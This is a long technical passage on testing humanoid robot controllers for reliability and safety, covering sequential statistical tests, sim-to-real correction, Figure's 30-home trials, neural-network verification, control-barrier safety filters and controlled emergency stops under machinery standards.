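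The navigation results in *Beyond Decoupled Control* show that a small comparison can settle little. On 15 simple simulated routes, HumiAct completed 13 and GR00T 10, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0 to 40 percentage points. Testing both policies on the same routes helps, because an unusually hard route counts against both. HumiAct completed three routes that GR00T failed, and failed none that GR00T completed. But if the policies were equally good, three such differences would all favour the same policy a quarter of the time.

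The way people run the trials can also favour one policy. If one policy runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, sunlight or warm motors may explain the difference in results. A tester who knows which policy is new may place the cup where it is slightly easier for that policy to pick up. In a blind, randomised comparison, software chooses which policy runs next, and the person resetting the scene does not know which one it chose.

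The Toyota Research Institute used blind, randomised trials to evaluate its large behaviour models, which are single policies trained on many tasks. Badithela and colleagues describe how the institute's researchers compared these models with policies trained on one task each, using real and simulated trials and a thorough statistical analysis. With a humanoid, the operator may recognise the older policy by its gait once the robot moves, so the trial may no longer be blind. Someone who sees only the final scene can still judge whether the task succeeded without seeing the gait, while a second person scores contacts from the video.

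### Stopping when the results look good

The 5% error rate of an ordinary significance test holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance and runs the test once. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the tester checks the results at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as the difference is significant. The chance of wrongly declaring a winner is then about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%.

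In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) also found that when they repeated a standard test as results came in from simulated comparisons, they wrongly concluded that one policy was better more often than the test's stated error limit allowed. Adding trials after an inconclusive result and rerunning the test causes the same problem.

Restarting the count after each failure can make a robot look safer than it is. A team that needs 300 clean trips may restart after each spill because it believes it has fixed the cause. If the fixes do nothing and the robot still spills on one trip in 100, the team will eventually get 300 clean trips in a row, after about 1,900 trips on average. Those last 300 trips alone would not distinguish the robot from a much better one. An outside assessor therefore needs the log of every trial, with the software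 version and the reason for each restart.

### Tests that allow early stopping

A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every trial without raising the error rate above a set limit. STEP, a sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, compares two policies as follows.

1. The tester sets the maximum number of trials per policy and the permitted chance of a false winner, such as 5%.
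2. Before any trial, a program divides that 5% evenly over the maximum number of trials.
3. For each trial number, the program calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping. It includes as many combinations as it can while keeping the chance of a false winner within the allowance so far, whatever success rate the two equal policies share.
4. After each pair of trials, the tester looks up the current score and either declares a winner or continues. If the maximum arrives first, the test gives no decision.

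The researchers applied STEP to trials on real robot arms. They ran the first two comparisons below with maximums of 50, 200 and 500 trials per policy, so their stopping points are ranges.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run for each | STEP could stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, before and after more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
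| Putting a carrot on a plate, in two settings | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two public models | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

Raising the towel test's maximum from 50 to 500 trials delayed the decision by only four, so a tester loses little by setting a high maximum. The carrot comparisons had gaps of eight and nine percentage points, and the sample-size formula gives roughly 450 to 490 trials each for gaps of that size. A developer who compared only the percentages would have named a winner in both cases.

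The same approach works for a safety limit. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Snyder and colleagues use as a benchmark, keeps a running score of how well two possible failure rates explain the results. Suppose a tester would reject a robot that spills 1% of cups and accept one that spills 0.1%. The score changes as follows:

$$\text{spill: } +\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}=+2.30,\qquad \text{clean trip: } \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}=-0.00905 .$$

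The tester rejects the robot if the score reaches +2.94 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.94. These limits keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting a robot to about 5% each. A robot with no spills passes after 326 trips, and each spill adds about 255 trips to the number needed to pass. A robot that spills twice within the first 185 trips is rejected. This test takes slightly longer than the rule requiring 300 trips without a spill, but it passes a robot with a 0.1% spill rate about 95% of the time, compared with 74% under that rule.

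Comparing eight policies with one another involves 28 pairs. If the tester divides a 5% error allowance equally among them, each pair gets less than 0.2% and needs many more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead gives larger shares to pairs that a simulator or a video world model predicts will be easy to tell apart. When the test decides a pair, that pair's share goes to the undecided pairs. Poor predictions can slow the ranking, but the limit on errors still holds. In experiments that included data from real robots, the method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier methods with similar guarantees.

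### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

Badithela and colleagues' 2025 method, SureSim, uses a small number of real trials to correct the bias in a large number of simulated ones.

1. Draw situations at random from the operating conditions and build each one in a simulator.
2. Run the policy in all of them in simulation.
3. Choose a small number of the same situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
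4. Average the differences between the paired real and simulated scores, and add the result to the simulated average.

With $Y_i$ as the real score in situation $i$, $f_i$ as the simulated one, $n$ pairs and $N$ additional simulated situations, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i .$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 60 paired situations in simulation but 70% on the real robot. If its simulated success rate over all 760 situations is 82%, subtracting the 10-percentage-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 72%. SureSim then calculates a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of trials, provided the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution.

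The team tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team measured how well it handled other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 more simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points on their scoring scale. SureSim saved more than 25% of the work needed to reach that width with real trials alone. Each real score was the average of five attempts, so the 60 pairs still required 300 attempts on the robot.

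For a second, more general policy, SureSim saved about 20% when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59. With an easier set of starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing. The correction term in the formula helps only if the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

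SureSim is much less useful for rare accidents. If 60 real trials and their paired simulations all end without a scald, the correction is zero. But scalds that the simulator misses could still happen in up to 5% of real attempts, no matter how many simulated runs the tester adds.

### Trials in one home

All these calculations assume independent trials that represent the operating conditions. Trials in one home share the same floor, furniture and lighting, so their results tend to agree. If the tester runs $m$ trials in each home and results from the same home have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth about

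$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating the average over all homes. With a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly low, 300 trials in one home are worth about ten. Ten trials in each of 30 homes are worth about 158.

Some dangers are present only in certain homes. If one home in ten has a glass door that the robot walks into, a tester who uses a single home has a 90% chance of missing the problem, whether the robot makes 30 trips there or 30,000. A tester needs 29 homes for a 95% chance of finding it, assuming the robot walks into the door in every home that has one. A problem that does not appear in 30 test homes could still exist in nearly 10% of all homes.

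Repeating the same starting arrangements within a room can also make trials less independent. In Snyder and colleagues' towel test, each policy had 50 trials, ten from each of five starting arrangements, so the result applies mainly to those five. For the carrot task, they drew the carrot's position and any distracting objects at random from stated options. Testers of a home robot can likewise randomize a chair's position, the lighting, a cup's contents and the path of a child-sized dummy.

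### Figure's trials in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure published unusually extensive trials of its Figure 03 humanoid in 30 unfamiliar homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot used a new model called Helix 2.5 and had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Salvador reports that it completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour.

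The robot had practised the three tasks, but not in these homes. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the trials, Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the task training data. Both models had the same task data and reset conditions.

Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. A trial failed if a person intervened for safety or time ran out, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), which gives the results for each task. The 95% intervals below are calculated from its counts.

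| Task | Requirement for success | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, bedding the right way round and covering the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59–74% |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54–70% |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32–48% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52–61% |

These intervals treat the trials as independent. There were 14 trials per home on average, so if outcomes within a home had a correlation of 0.1, the 420 trials would give only as much information as about 183 independent ones, and the overall interval would widen to 49–63%. The homes were all in one region, and a reporter for GeekPark (极客公园) thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes in the videos. The rate in a dark, cluttered flat could be lower.

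The comparison with the 9% model is much more reliable. About a dozen independent trials of each model would usually detect a gap of 47 percentage points. The models' training differed only in the use of Index, so the result is strong evidence that the human recordings helped with these tasks.

Whole-task scores make individual movements look less reliable than they are. If each toy had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% chance of getting all 14 would mean about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel for the towel result. According to 极客公园, Sunday Robotics, a competitor, reported 778 successes in 785 attempts to fold single garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, but the two companies' tests differ too much to rank them fairly.

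Sunday's co-founder Tony Zhao responded to Figure's results by arguing that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, went too far in taking the 44% failure rate as proof that imitation learning does not generalise at all, because the same data show a large improvement in homes the robot had never entered. Zhao's objection is stronger, because a household could not leave a robot with this failure rate to do chores alone.

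None of these percentages measures safety. A trial counted as one of the 183 failures whether the robot left one toy on the floor or a person had to stop it because it was about to hurt someone. A successful trial could also include a collision, as on HumiAct's obstacle routes. Figure's chief executive posted four hours of video from the homes (Adcock, 2026), which an outside tester could check for collisions. To estimate a collision rate from the video, the tester would also need to know how Figure chose the footage.

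### What to record besides success

A higher success rate can come with more collisions. In *Beyond Decoupled Control*, HumiAct completed 8 of 15 simulated routes with obstacles and GR00T completed 5 of 15, but HumiAct hit an obstacle with more than 10 newtons of force in 7 runs and GR00T in 4. With 15 runs each, the difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because a robot that stops early has less opportunity to hit anything.

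Testers should record the hours, distance and number of attempts along with every safety event.

| Event | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Fall | Surface, task, direction of the fall, and who or what was within reach |
| Contact | The part of the robot, what it touched, speed, peak force and duration |
| Near miss | Smallest distance to a person or dummy, and the closing speed |
| Intervention | Who stepped in, why, and what the robot was doing |

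The tester has to define a near miss before the trials. It might be defined as the robot's hand passing within 10 cm of the dummy's head at more than 0.25 m/s, the permitted speed for contact with the skull for the 3 kg arm in the earlier example. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they make it easier to detect a change in safety. If near misses decrease from 40 to 20 over the same number of hours after a software change, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 70 comparisons. A decrease from two injuries to one would be very weak evidence of improvement. But fewer near misses mean fewer injuries only if the two have similar causes. For example, a robot that avoids people well may still injure them by dropping hot pans.

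Interventions are harder to interpret because stopping the robot prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened. Suppose a tester runs 300 trials, with five interventions and no injuries. The upper bound on the share of trials that are harmful is 1% if none of the five interventions prevented harm, and 3.5% if all five did. The tester should report the higher figure unless a replay with a dummy gives good reason to reclassify an intervention.

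The log should record remote help separately. Salvador notes that owners of 1X's NEO can schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Hours under teleoperation reflect the operator and the robot together, so they cannot count towards the policy's clean hours. Hours in which an operator only watches, ready to take over, can count towards a claim about the supervised robot, but they do not show how it would behave unsupervised.

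## What can be proved mathematically about the controller

A robot that makes 300 trips without a spill may still spill on the next one. A mathematical proof would cover every situation within a stated range, including untested ones. Some researchers try to prove properties of the policy's neural network. Others add a safety filter and prove properties of the filter instead. The filter is a simpler layer that changes any policy command that would break a stated safety condition. By late 2026, proofs about the network mainly covered small machines. Filters were running on real humanoids, but their guarantees depended on assumptions that a tester still has to check.

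### Bounding a network's output

Adversarial search can find a sensor error that makes a robot fall, but it cannot show that no such error exists. A neural-network verifier can prove limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a given range, such as all tilt readings within 3° of the true one.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier does this. The awkward parts of many networks are their ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$, the verifier encloses the unit's output between two straight lines:

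$$s\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell},\qquad 0\le s\le 1 .$$

It then works back through the network, layer by layer, until it has bounded the output in terms of the input alone.

A toy network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, has a largest possible output of 1. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a limit of 2, even though they can never both be positive. The verifier can get a tighter limit by bounding each unit from above with a line in x, (x + 1)/2 for the first and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When it adds the lines, x cancels and the limit is exactly 1.

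In larger networks, these limits are often too loose to prove anything. The verifier then splits the input range in two and tries again on each half. In a smaller range, more of the units stay on or off, and a single straight line describes each of those units exactly. The verifier keeps splitting until every piece passes, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

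*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 verifiers, with alpha-beta-CROWN first, and still calls neural-network verification an open problem. It also reports that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. A result very close to a limit can therefore depend on the software that runs the network, so a tester should ask for a proof that leaves some margin from the limit.

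The input range is also hard to define for a policy that uses a camera. A tester can specify that every pixel may be two levels brighter or darker, but cannot write a formula for "every picture with a toddler in it". Verifiers are therefore better suited to networks that use joint readings than to those that use images.

### Following the motion over time

Each movement changes the controller's next input, so keeping one output within limits does not keep the robot upright. Reachability analysis therefore repeats the calculation at each step. It starts with a set of possible states, computes a box that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, and uses that box as the next starting set. If no box includes a fall or a collision, the robot cannot fall or collide during the period analysed, provided the model of its motion is right.

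The boxes are always somewhat too large, and the excess builds up. If each step makes the box 5% too wide, then at 50 steps a second it is more than 11 times too wide after one second. It may then include falls that the real robot could never have. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from failure to find all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid it. The standard form of the method calculates a value for every cell of a grid.

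Lyapunov methods avoid tracing the motion. They use a function $V$ that works like the height of a marble in a bowl. It is zero when the robot is at rest in its target posture and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink at every step:

$$V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t).$$

With $\kappa=0.1$, $V$ falls by at least 10% a step. From anywhere in the certified region, the robot therefore settles into the target posture.

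No general method exists for finding $V$, so researchers often train a second network to supply it. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a network can meet the conditions at every sampled state but violate them between those states. The paper's program divides the possible states into regions where $V$ is linear, checks each region and sends any counterexamples back for more training. In a small example with two state variables, a candidate $V$ with eight neurons produced 16 regions and failed in ten of them. The paper also proves that this kind of check is co-NP-complete, so the time any known exact method needs can increase very rapidly with the size of the problem.

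### Why the proofs stop at small machines

The competition's Lyapunov benchmark is a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe its state: two for position, one for tilt, and three for how fast these change. A grid with 100 values for each number has $10^{12}$ cells. A computer that checks a billion cells a second could check them all in 17 minutes.

A humanoid with 29 joints has 58 joint angles and speeds, plus 12 numbers for the position, orientation and motion of its trunk. That makes 70 state variables, and the same grid has

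$$100^{70}=10^{140}\ \text{cells}.$$

Verifiers check fewer pieces than a uniform grid would require because they split a range only where necessary. But halving each of the 70 ranges once would produce about $10^{21}$ pieces. Checking them at a million pieces a second would take about 37 million years.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for a ring of linked systems with two to eight state variables. The certified region covered 86.88% of the box of possible states with two variables, 30.47% with four, 6.06% with six and 0.85% with eight, which leaves more than 99% of the eight-variable states without a proof. Much of this drop is due to geometry, since the largest ball that fits in a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions and only 1.6% in eight.

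Guarantees for legged robots cover only part of their behaviour. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a walking policy with a guarantee that nearby trajectories converge, which limits how far the robot strays from its intended motion. This is useful for balance but does not rule out collisions, because the intended path could itself lead the robot into a child.

Researchers have also applied reachability to a planner above the walking controller. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a four-legged robot completed an obstacle course in 58.6 seconds with a model-based walking controller and in 17.9 seconds with a learned one. In tests before the hardware trials, collisions occasionally occurred when the assumptions behind the guarantee did not hold. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a similar approach on a real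 G1, filtering its high-level movement commands while the built-in controller moves its 29 joints. None of these results proves that a learned humanoid controller will stay upright.

### How a safety filter works

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from breaking a safety condition.

1. An engineer writes safety as $h(x)\ge 0$. If the robot's hand must stay at least 0.3 m from a person and the current distance is $d$, then $h=d-0.3$.
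2. The filter limits how quickly $h$ may shrink: $\dfrac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$.
3. If the policy's command meets this limit, the filter passes it on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the filter finds the command $u$ that meets the limit and is closest to the policy's command, by minimising $\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2$.

Suppose the hand is 0.8 m from a person and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. Then $h$ is 0.5 m, and the hand may approach at no more than 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s. If the policy commands 1.5 m/s towards the person and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and does not change the sideways speed. The speed limit falls as the hand gets closer.

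| Distance to the person | $h$ | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0 | 0 |

The limit in step 2 implies that $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. Even if the hand always approaches as fast as the filter permits, it is still 0.37 m away after one second. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it holds for a network of any size.

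Because people also move, the filter has to limit the speed at which the hand and the person approach each other. If a toddler runs at the hand at 1.5 m/s from half a metre away, the hand must retreat at 1.1 m/s. If the hand cannot move that fast, no command meets the filter's condition.

Motors take time to change a hand's speed, so a filter that acts on motor torques applies the same kind of limit twice. It defines $h_2=dh/dt+\alpha h$ and requires $dh_2/dt\ge-\alpha_2 h_2$. At 0.8 m and 1 m/s, $h_2$ is zero, so the hand must already be slowing down at a rate of at least 2 m/s².

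### A margin for error on a 100 kg humanoid

The proof assumes that the hand moves exactly as commanded. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, allow for errors by adding a term to the limit:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\|\nabla h\|^2 .$$

Here $\nabla h$ measures how strongly $h$ responds to movement, and its size is 1 if the filter controls the hand's velocity directly. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the filter more restrictive. With $\varepsilon=10$ in the example, the hand may approach at 0.9 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and it stops at 35 cm instead of 30 cm. If it drifts towards the person up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, it still stays outside 30 cm. With a drift of 0.3 m/s, it can come as close as 20 cm. The guarantee that a bounded error can cause only a bounded breach is called input-to-state safety.

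The team used TOCABI, a humanoid that has 33 joints, stands 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg. Its controller is model-based, and the team leaves learned policies to future work. The filter adjusts the planned joint speeds 2,000 times a second, before another layer turns them into torques that keep the robot balanced. The filter enforces joint limits, keeps the limbs from hitting each other or nearby objects, and keeps each hand within a set distance of its shoulder.

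In simulation, the researchers made every part of the robot 20% heavier than the controller's model assumed, then commanded the hands to trace circles that passed through the torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. A standard barrier filter prevented only about half of the collisions, whatever the value of $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon=10$, the new filter prevented all of them for values of $\alpha$ up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, the commanded speeds became jerky near the boundary and collisions returned.

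The real robot weighed 102 kg, compared with 96 kg in the model. It balanced on one leg while the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder. In another experiment, a remote operator repeatedly steered the robot's right hand towards a box on a table. With $\varepsilon=30$, the hand stayed clear of the box in all four attempts. With $\varepsilon=50$, the filter's shapes for the hand and the box overlapped in all three attempts, by up to 8 cm. The sphere that represented the box extended only about 4 to 8.5 cm beyond it, so an 8 cm overlap could mean a real collision.

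The theorem shows how a breach depends on the size of the error, but the team chose cautious values for $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ by trial, without first measuring the largest error. A tester who wants to rely on the theorem has to measure that error.

### Filters around learned humanoid policies

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, a project led by Caltech, put a filter around a learned walking policy on a G1. The filter changes the speed and turning commands that the policy receives, and it treats the robot as a disc moving across the floor. The team recorded about six minutes of walking with each of two walking controllers and trained a model of how the robot's real movement differed from its commands. Because this difference is partly random, the filter applies its condition to the expected value of $h$ at the next step:

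$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_{k+1})\big]\ge a\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<a<1 .$$

The user chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe region within a set number of steps, and the program calculates the $a$ that achieves it.

In tests with a standard barrier filter, the real robot either collided with an obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, it walked past the obstacle without contact. It also avoided pedestrians outdoors, using its own sensors, while a person gave joystick commands.

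The permitted probability of a violation adds up over time. In the team's simulation, each guarantee covered ten steps of 0.01 seconds, or a tenth of a second. If the permitted probability is one in a million for each tenth of a second, the total for an hour is 3.6%, which would allow a violation about every 28 hours. The true rate can be much lower, and the simulated violations were well below the target. But the bound alone is far too weak to guarantee at most one failure in a million hours. It also depends on six minutes of walking being representative, and the team proved it only for a single obstacle.

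In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) filter the movement of the whole body, using two existing learned controllers, SONIC and TWIST2, without retraining either. One filter corrects the motion the controller is told to follow, and another corrects the controller's commands to the motors. They tested the filters in simulation on arm movements that would make the robot hit itself and on a karate chop aimed at a table. The results table gives the share of frames in which the robot broke the safety condition, with 100 trials for each combination of filter and motion.

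| Filter | Self-collision, TWIST2 | Self-collision, SONIC | Karate chop, TWIST2 | Karate chop, SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 37.7% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| On the planned motion | 8.5% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| On the motor commands | 0.35% | 1.24% | 0.28% | 3.10% |
| On both | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.29% |

Filtering only the planned motion was not enough because the controllers overshot it. On a real G1, filtering only the motor commands led to small violations during fast movement, which supports using both filters.

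These filters account for only the next time step. When the simulated robot walked towards a bar at head height, it could avoid the bar by crouching or bending backwards, but bending backwards made it unstable. The filter has no way of choosing between them. A filter that assumes the feet stay planted also has no solution when something moves towards a standing robot, because the robot has to take a step.

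A filter can also disrupt the policy it is added to. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in which a real G1, controlled by the TWIST2 policy, had to follow a reaching motion that passed too close to a basketball. The filter held the hand back, TWIST2 kept commanding it forward to correct the error, and the robot began to thrash. Operators had to use the emergency stop in five of ten trials. After the team retrained TWIST2 with the filter active and gave it information about the constraint, there were no emergency stops in ten trials.

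If the two versions were equally good, all five stops would occur with the version before retraining only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the retrained version's ten trials without a stop show only that its stop rate is below about 26%. It also broke the distance condition for 8% of the recorded time, down from 47%, with the filter on throughout. Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional guarantee, so a tester has to test the filter and the policy together.

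Another approach builds safety into the training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports substantially fewer safety violations than with standard training in simulated whole-body tasks on a G1. But standard training with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, so the practical advantage is unclear.

### What the guarantee depends on

The main objection to safety filters is that the guarantee depends on the model, the sensing and the choice of $h$, any of which can be wrong in a kitchen.

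The model used by Morton and colleagues assumes a flat floor and feet that do not slip. On a wet tile, the robot's real motion can differ from the calculated motion just when the filter intervenes. An input-to-state safety margin covers such errors only up to a certain size. A tester can estimate how large the errors are by comparing commanded and actual hand speeds across many movements, including some with a heavy pan and some on slippery floors, but larger errors may still occur in use.

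Sensing errors make the calculated $h$ wrong. If the camera system places a person 20 cm further away than they are, the hand in the example can come within 10 cm of them while the calculated $h$ stays positive. Most of these experiments avoided the separate problem of detecting people reliably. Mohnot and colleagues tracked the basketball with motion capture, and Lee and colleagues put printed markers on their obstacle, but SHIELD used the robot's own sensors.

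The filter protects only what $h$ describes. If the robot holds a knife that extends 20 cm beyond its hand, the tip can be 10 cm from a person who is 30 cm from the hand. SHIELD's disc has a radius of 38 cm, so it does not cover an arm that reaches further. A distance condition also does not prevent the robot from falling, and a robot that leans away from one person may fall on another.

Several conditions can conflict, for instance when children are on both sides of the robot. Some filters then relax a condition slightly so they can still produce a command, but Lee and colleagues note that the filter may then no longer guarantee safety. Testers should log every relaxation, because frequent ones mean the guarantee often does not apply. Replacing the formula with a learned filter brings back the original difficulty. *Shield-Loco* (2026) warns that such filters remain vulnerable in situations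 unlike their training data.

Even a perfect proof of the filter's equations is not enough to assign the filter a performance level, because the hardware running it can still fail, and the robot then needs a safe way to stop.

AI-written proofs are, however, making it more practical to verify the ordinary software around the policy, including the filter's own program.

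## Designing and testing a safe stop for a robot that must balance

If the controller fails on most machines, a switch can cut the power and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt. A humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over, because its joints can no longer produce the torque that holds it up. Even if brakes locked every joint, an average humanoid leaning by 2° would be leaning by about 20° a second later. The robot therefore has to stop under control, and the learned controller under test is often the only one that can do this.

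### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. The definitions below follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, and the last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Allowed as a stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Off | Yes |
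| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a halt, then power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt and stay powered | On | No |

A humanoid that stops and stays standing needs power the whole time. This best fits stop category 2, the only category not allowed for an emergency stop. If the robot first sits or kneels in a posture it can hold without its motors, the power can go off and the stop belongs to category 1. In both cases, people's safety depends on the balance controller until the robot is stable.

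Balanced standing is an active safe state, meaning the robot can hold it only while its controller keeps working. Machinery standards instead assume that a machine is safe once its power is off. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

### The Siemens work cell

Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, surrounded a Unitree G1 with certified safety equipment to find out which part of the stop nobody can certify. The robot picks up a one-inch cube and carries it between two stations along a conveyor, in a 3 m by 1.5 m space. The conveyor closes off most of the space, and a light curtain (a row of light beams) guards the open side.

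1. A person breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop.
2. A safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, receives the signal and decides to stop the robot.
3. It sends the command over industrial Wi-Fi, using a protocol that numbers and checks each message. If valid messages stop arriving within a set time, the robot has to stop as well.
4. Software on the robot's own computer receives the command and passes it to the walking policy.
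5. The policy brings the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot may not move again until an operator resets the system by hand.

Engineers can use established methods to assess the equipment outside the robot. The robot's own computer is ordinary hardware with no safety rating, and nobody has determined how often the walking policy fails to stop the robot safely. The G1 also had a laser scanner that stopped it in front of obstacles, but the team left the scanner out of the safety argument because nobody had assessed its reliability.

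For comparison, the team used a Siemens example of an emergency stop on an ordinary machine, where two electrical switches called contactors cut the power.

| Part of the stop | Ordinary machine | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.91 | Light curtain or button |
| Decision | Safety controller | 5.00 | Safety controller |
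| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 | Radio link, robot's computer and walking policy, with no known rate |
| Total | | 7.35 | Unknown |

The total rate is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, which meets PL e, the highest performance level. A second standard's method gives one in about 81 million hours, mostly because it uses a contactor failure rate five times higher. Both results apply only to the components in the example. The team has not yet calculated rates for the light curtain and safety controller in its own cell.

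The failure rates of the parts add up, so a part that fails far more often than the others accounts for most of the total. Suppose someone interrupts the light curtain once an hour and the robot falls in one stop out of 100. The system then has one dangerous failure every 100 hours on average, more than a million times the rate in the example. A better light curtain would not noticeably lower the total rate.

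### How long the stop takes

Ding and colleagues divided the response time into stages.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Command crosses the radio link | 30–39 ms, limit 192 ms | Measured, limit from settings |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
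| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured on video |

The longest times add up to about 1.1 s, of which the robot's own stop takes 1.0 s. This total uses the radio delay the team measured. The protocol allows up to 192 ms before it treats the link as lost, so a guaranteed limit must include that figure and is 1.27 s.

The team then tested link failures by switching off the Wi-Fi access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection and halting the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s.

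Twelve successes are encouraging, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 22% overall and 63% for any one of the four faults, each of which had only three trials. The slowest stop took longer than the calculated worst case of 1.1 s, so a tester should plan for at least 1.3 s.

The team plans 20 to 30 trials for each of eight situations, including a person breaking the beam while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. The team has not yet reported how often the robot stops safely in these situations, or how the robot's stopping distance changes with speed. Showing that fewer than one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall would take about 3,000 stops without a fall. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of testing, and the gantry strap would have to be slack enough not to help the robot balance.

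### How far away people have to be

ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective equipment, gives the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard:

$$S = K\,T + C .$$

Here $K$ is the person's approach speed, set at 1.6 m/s for walking, and $T$ is the total stopping time. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. It equals $8(d-14)$ mm, where $d$ is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With $T=1.1$ s, a person covers $1.6 \times 1.1 = 1.76$ m before the robot stops. If the curtain detects objects 30 mm wide, $C$ adds 0.13 m.

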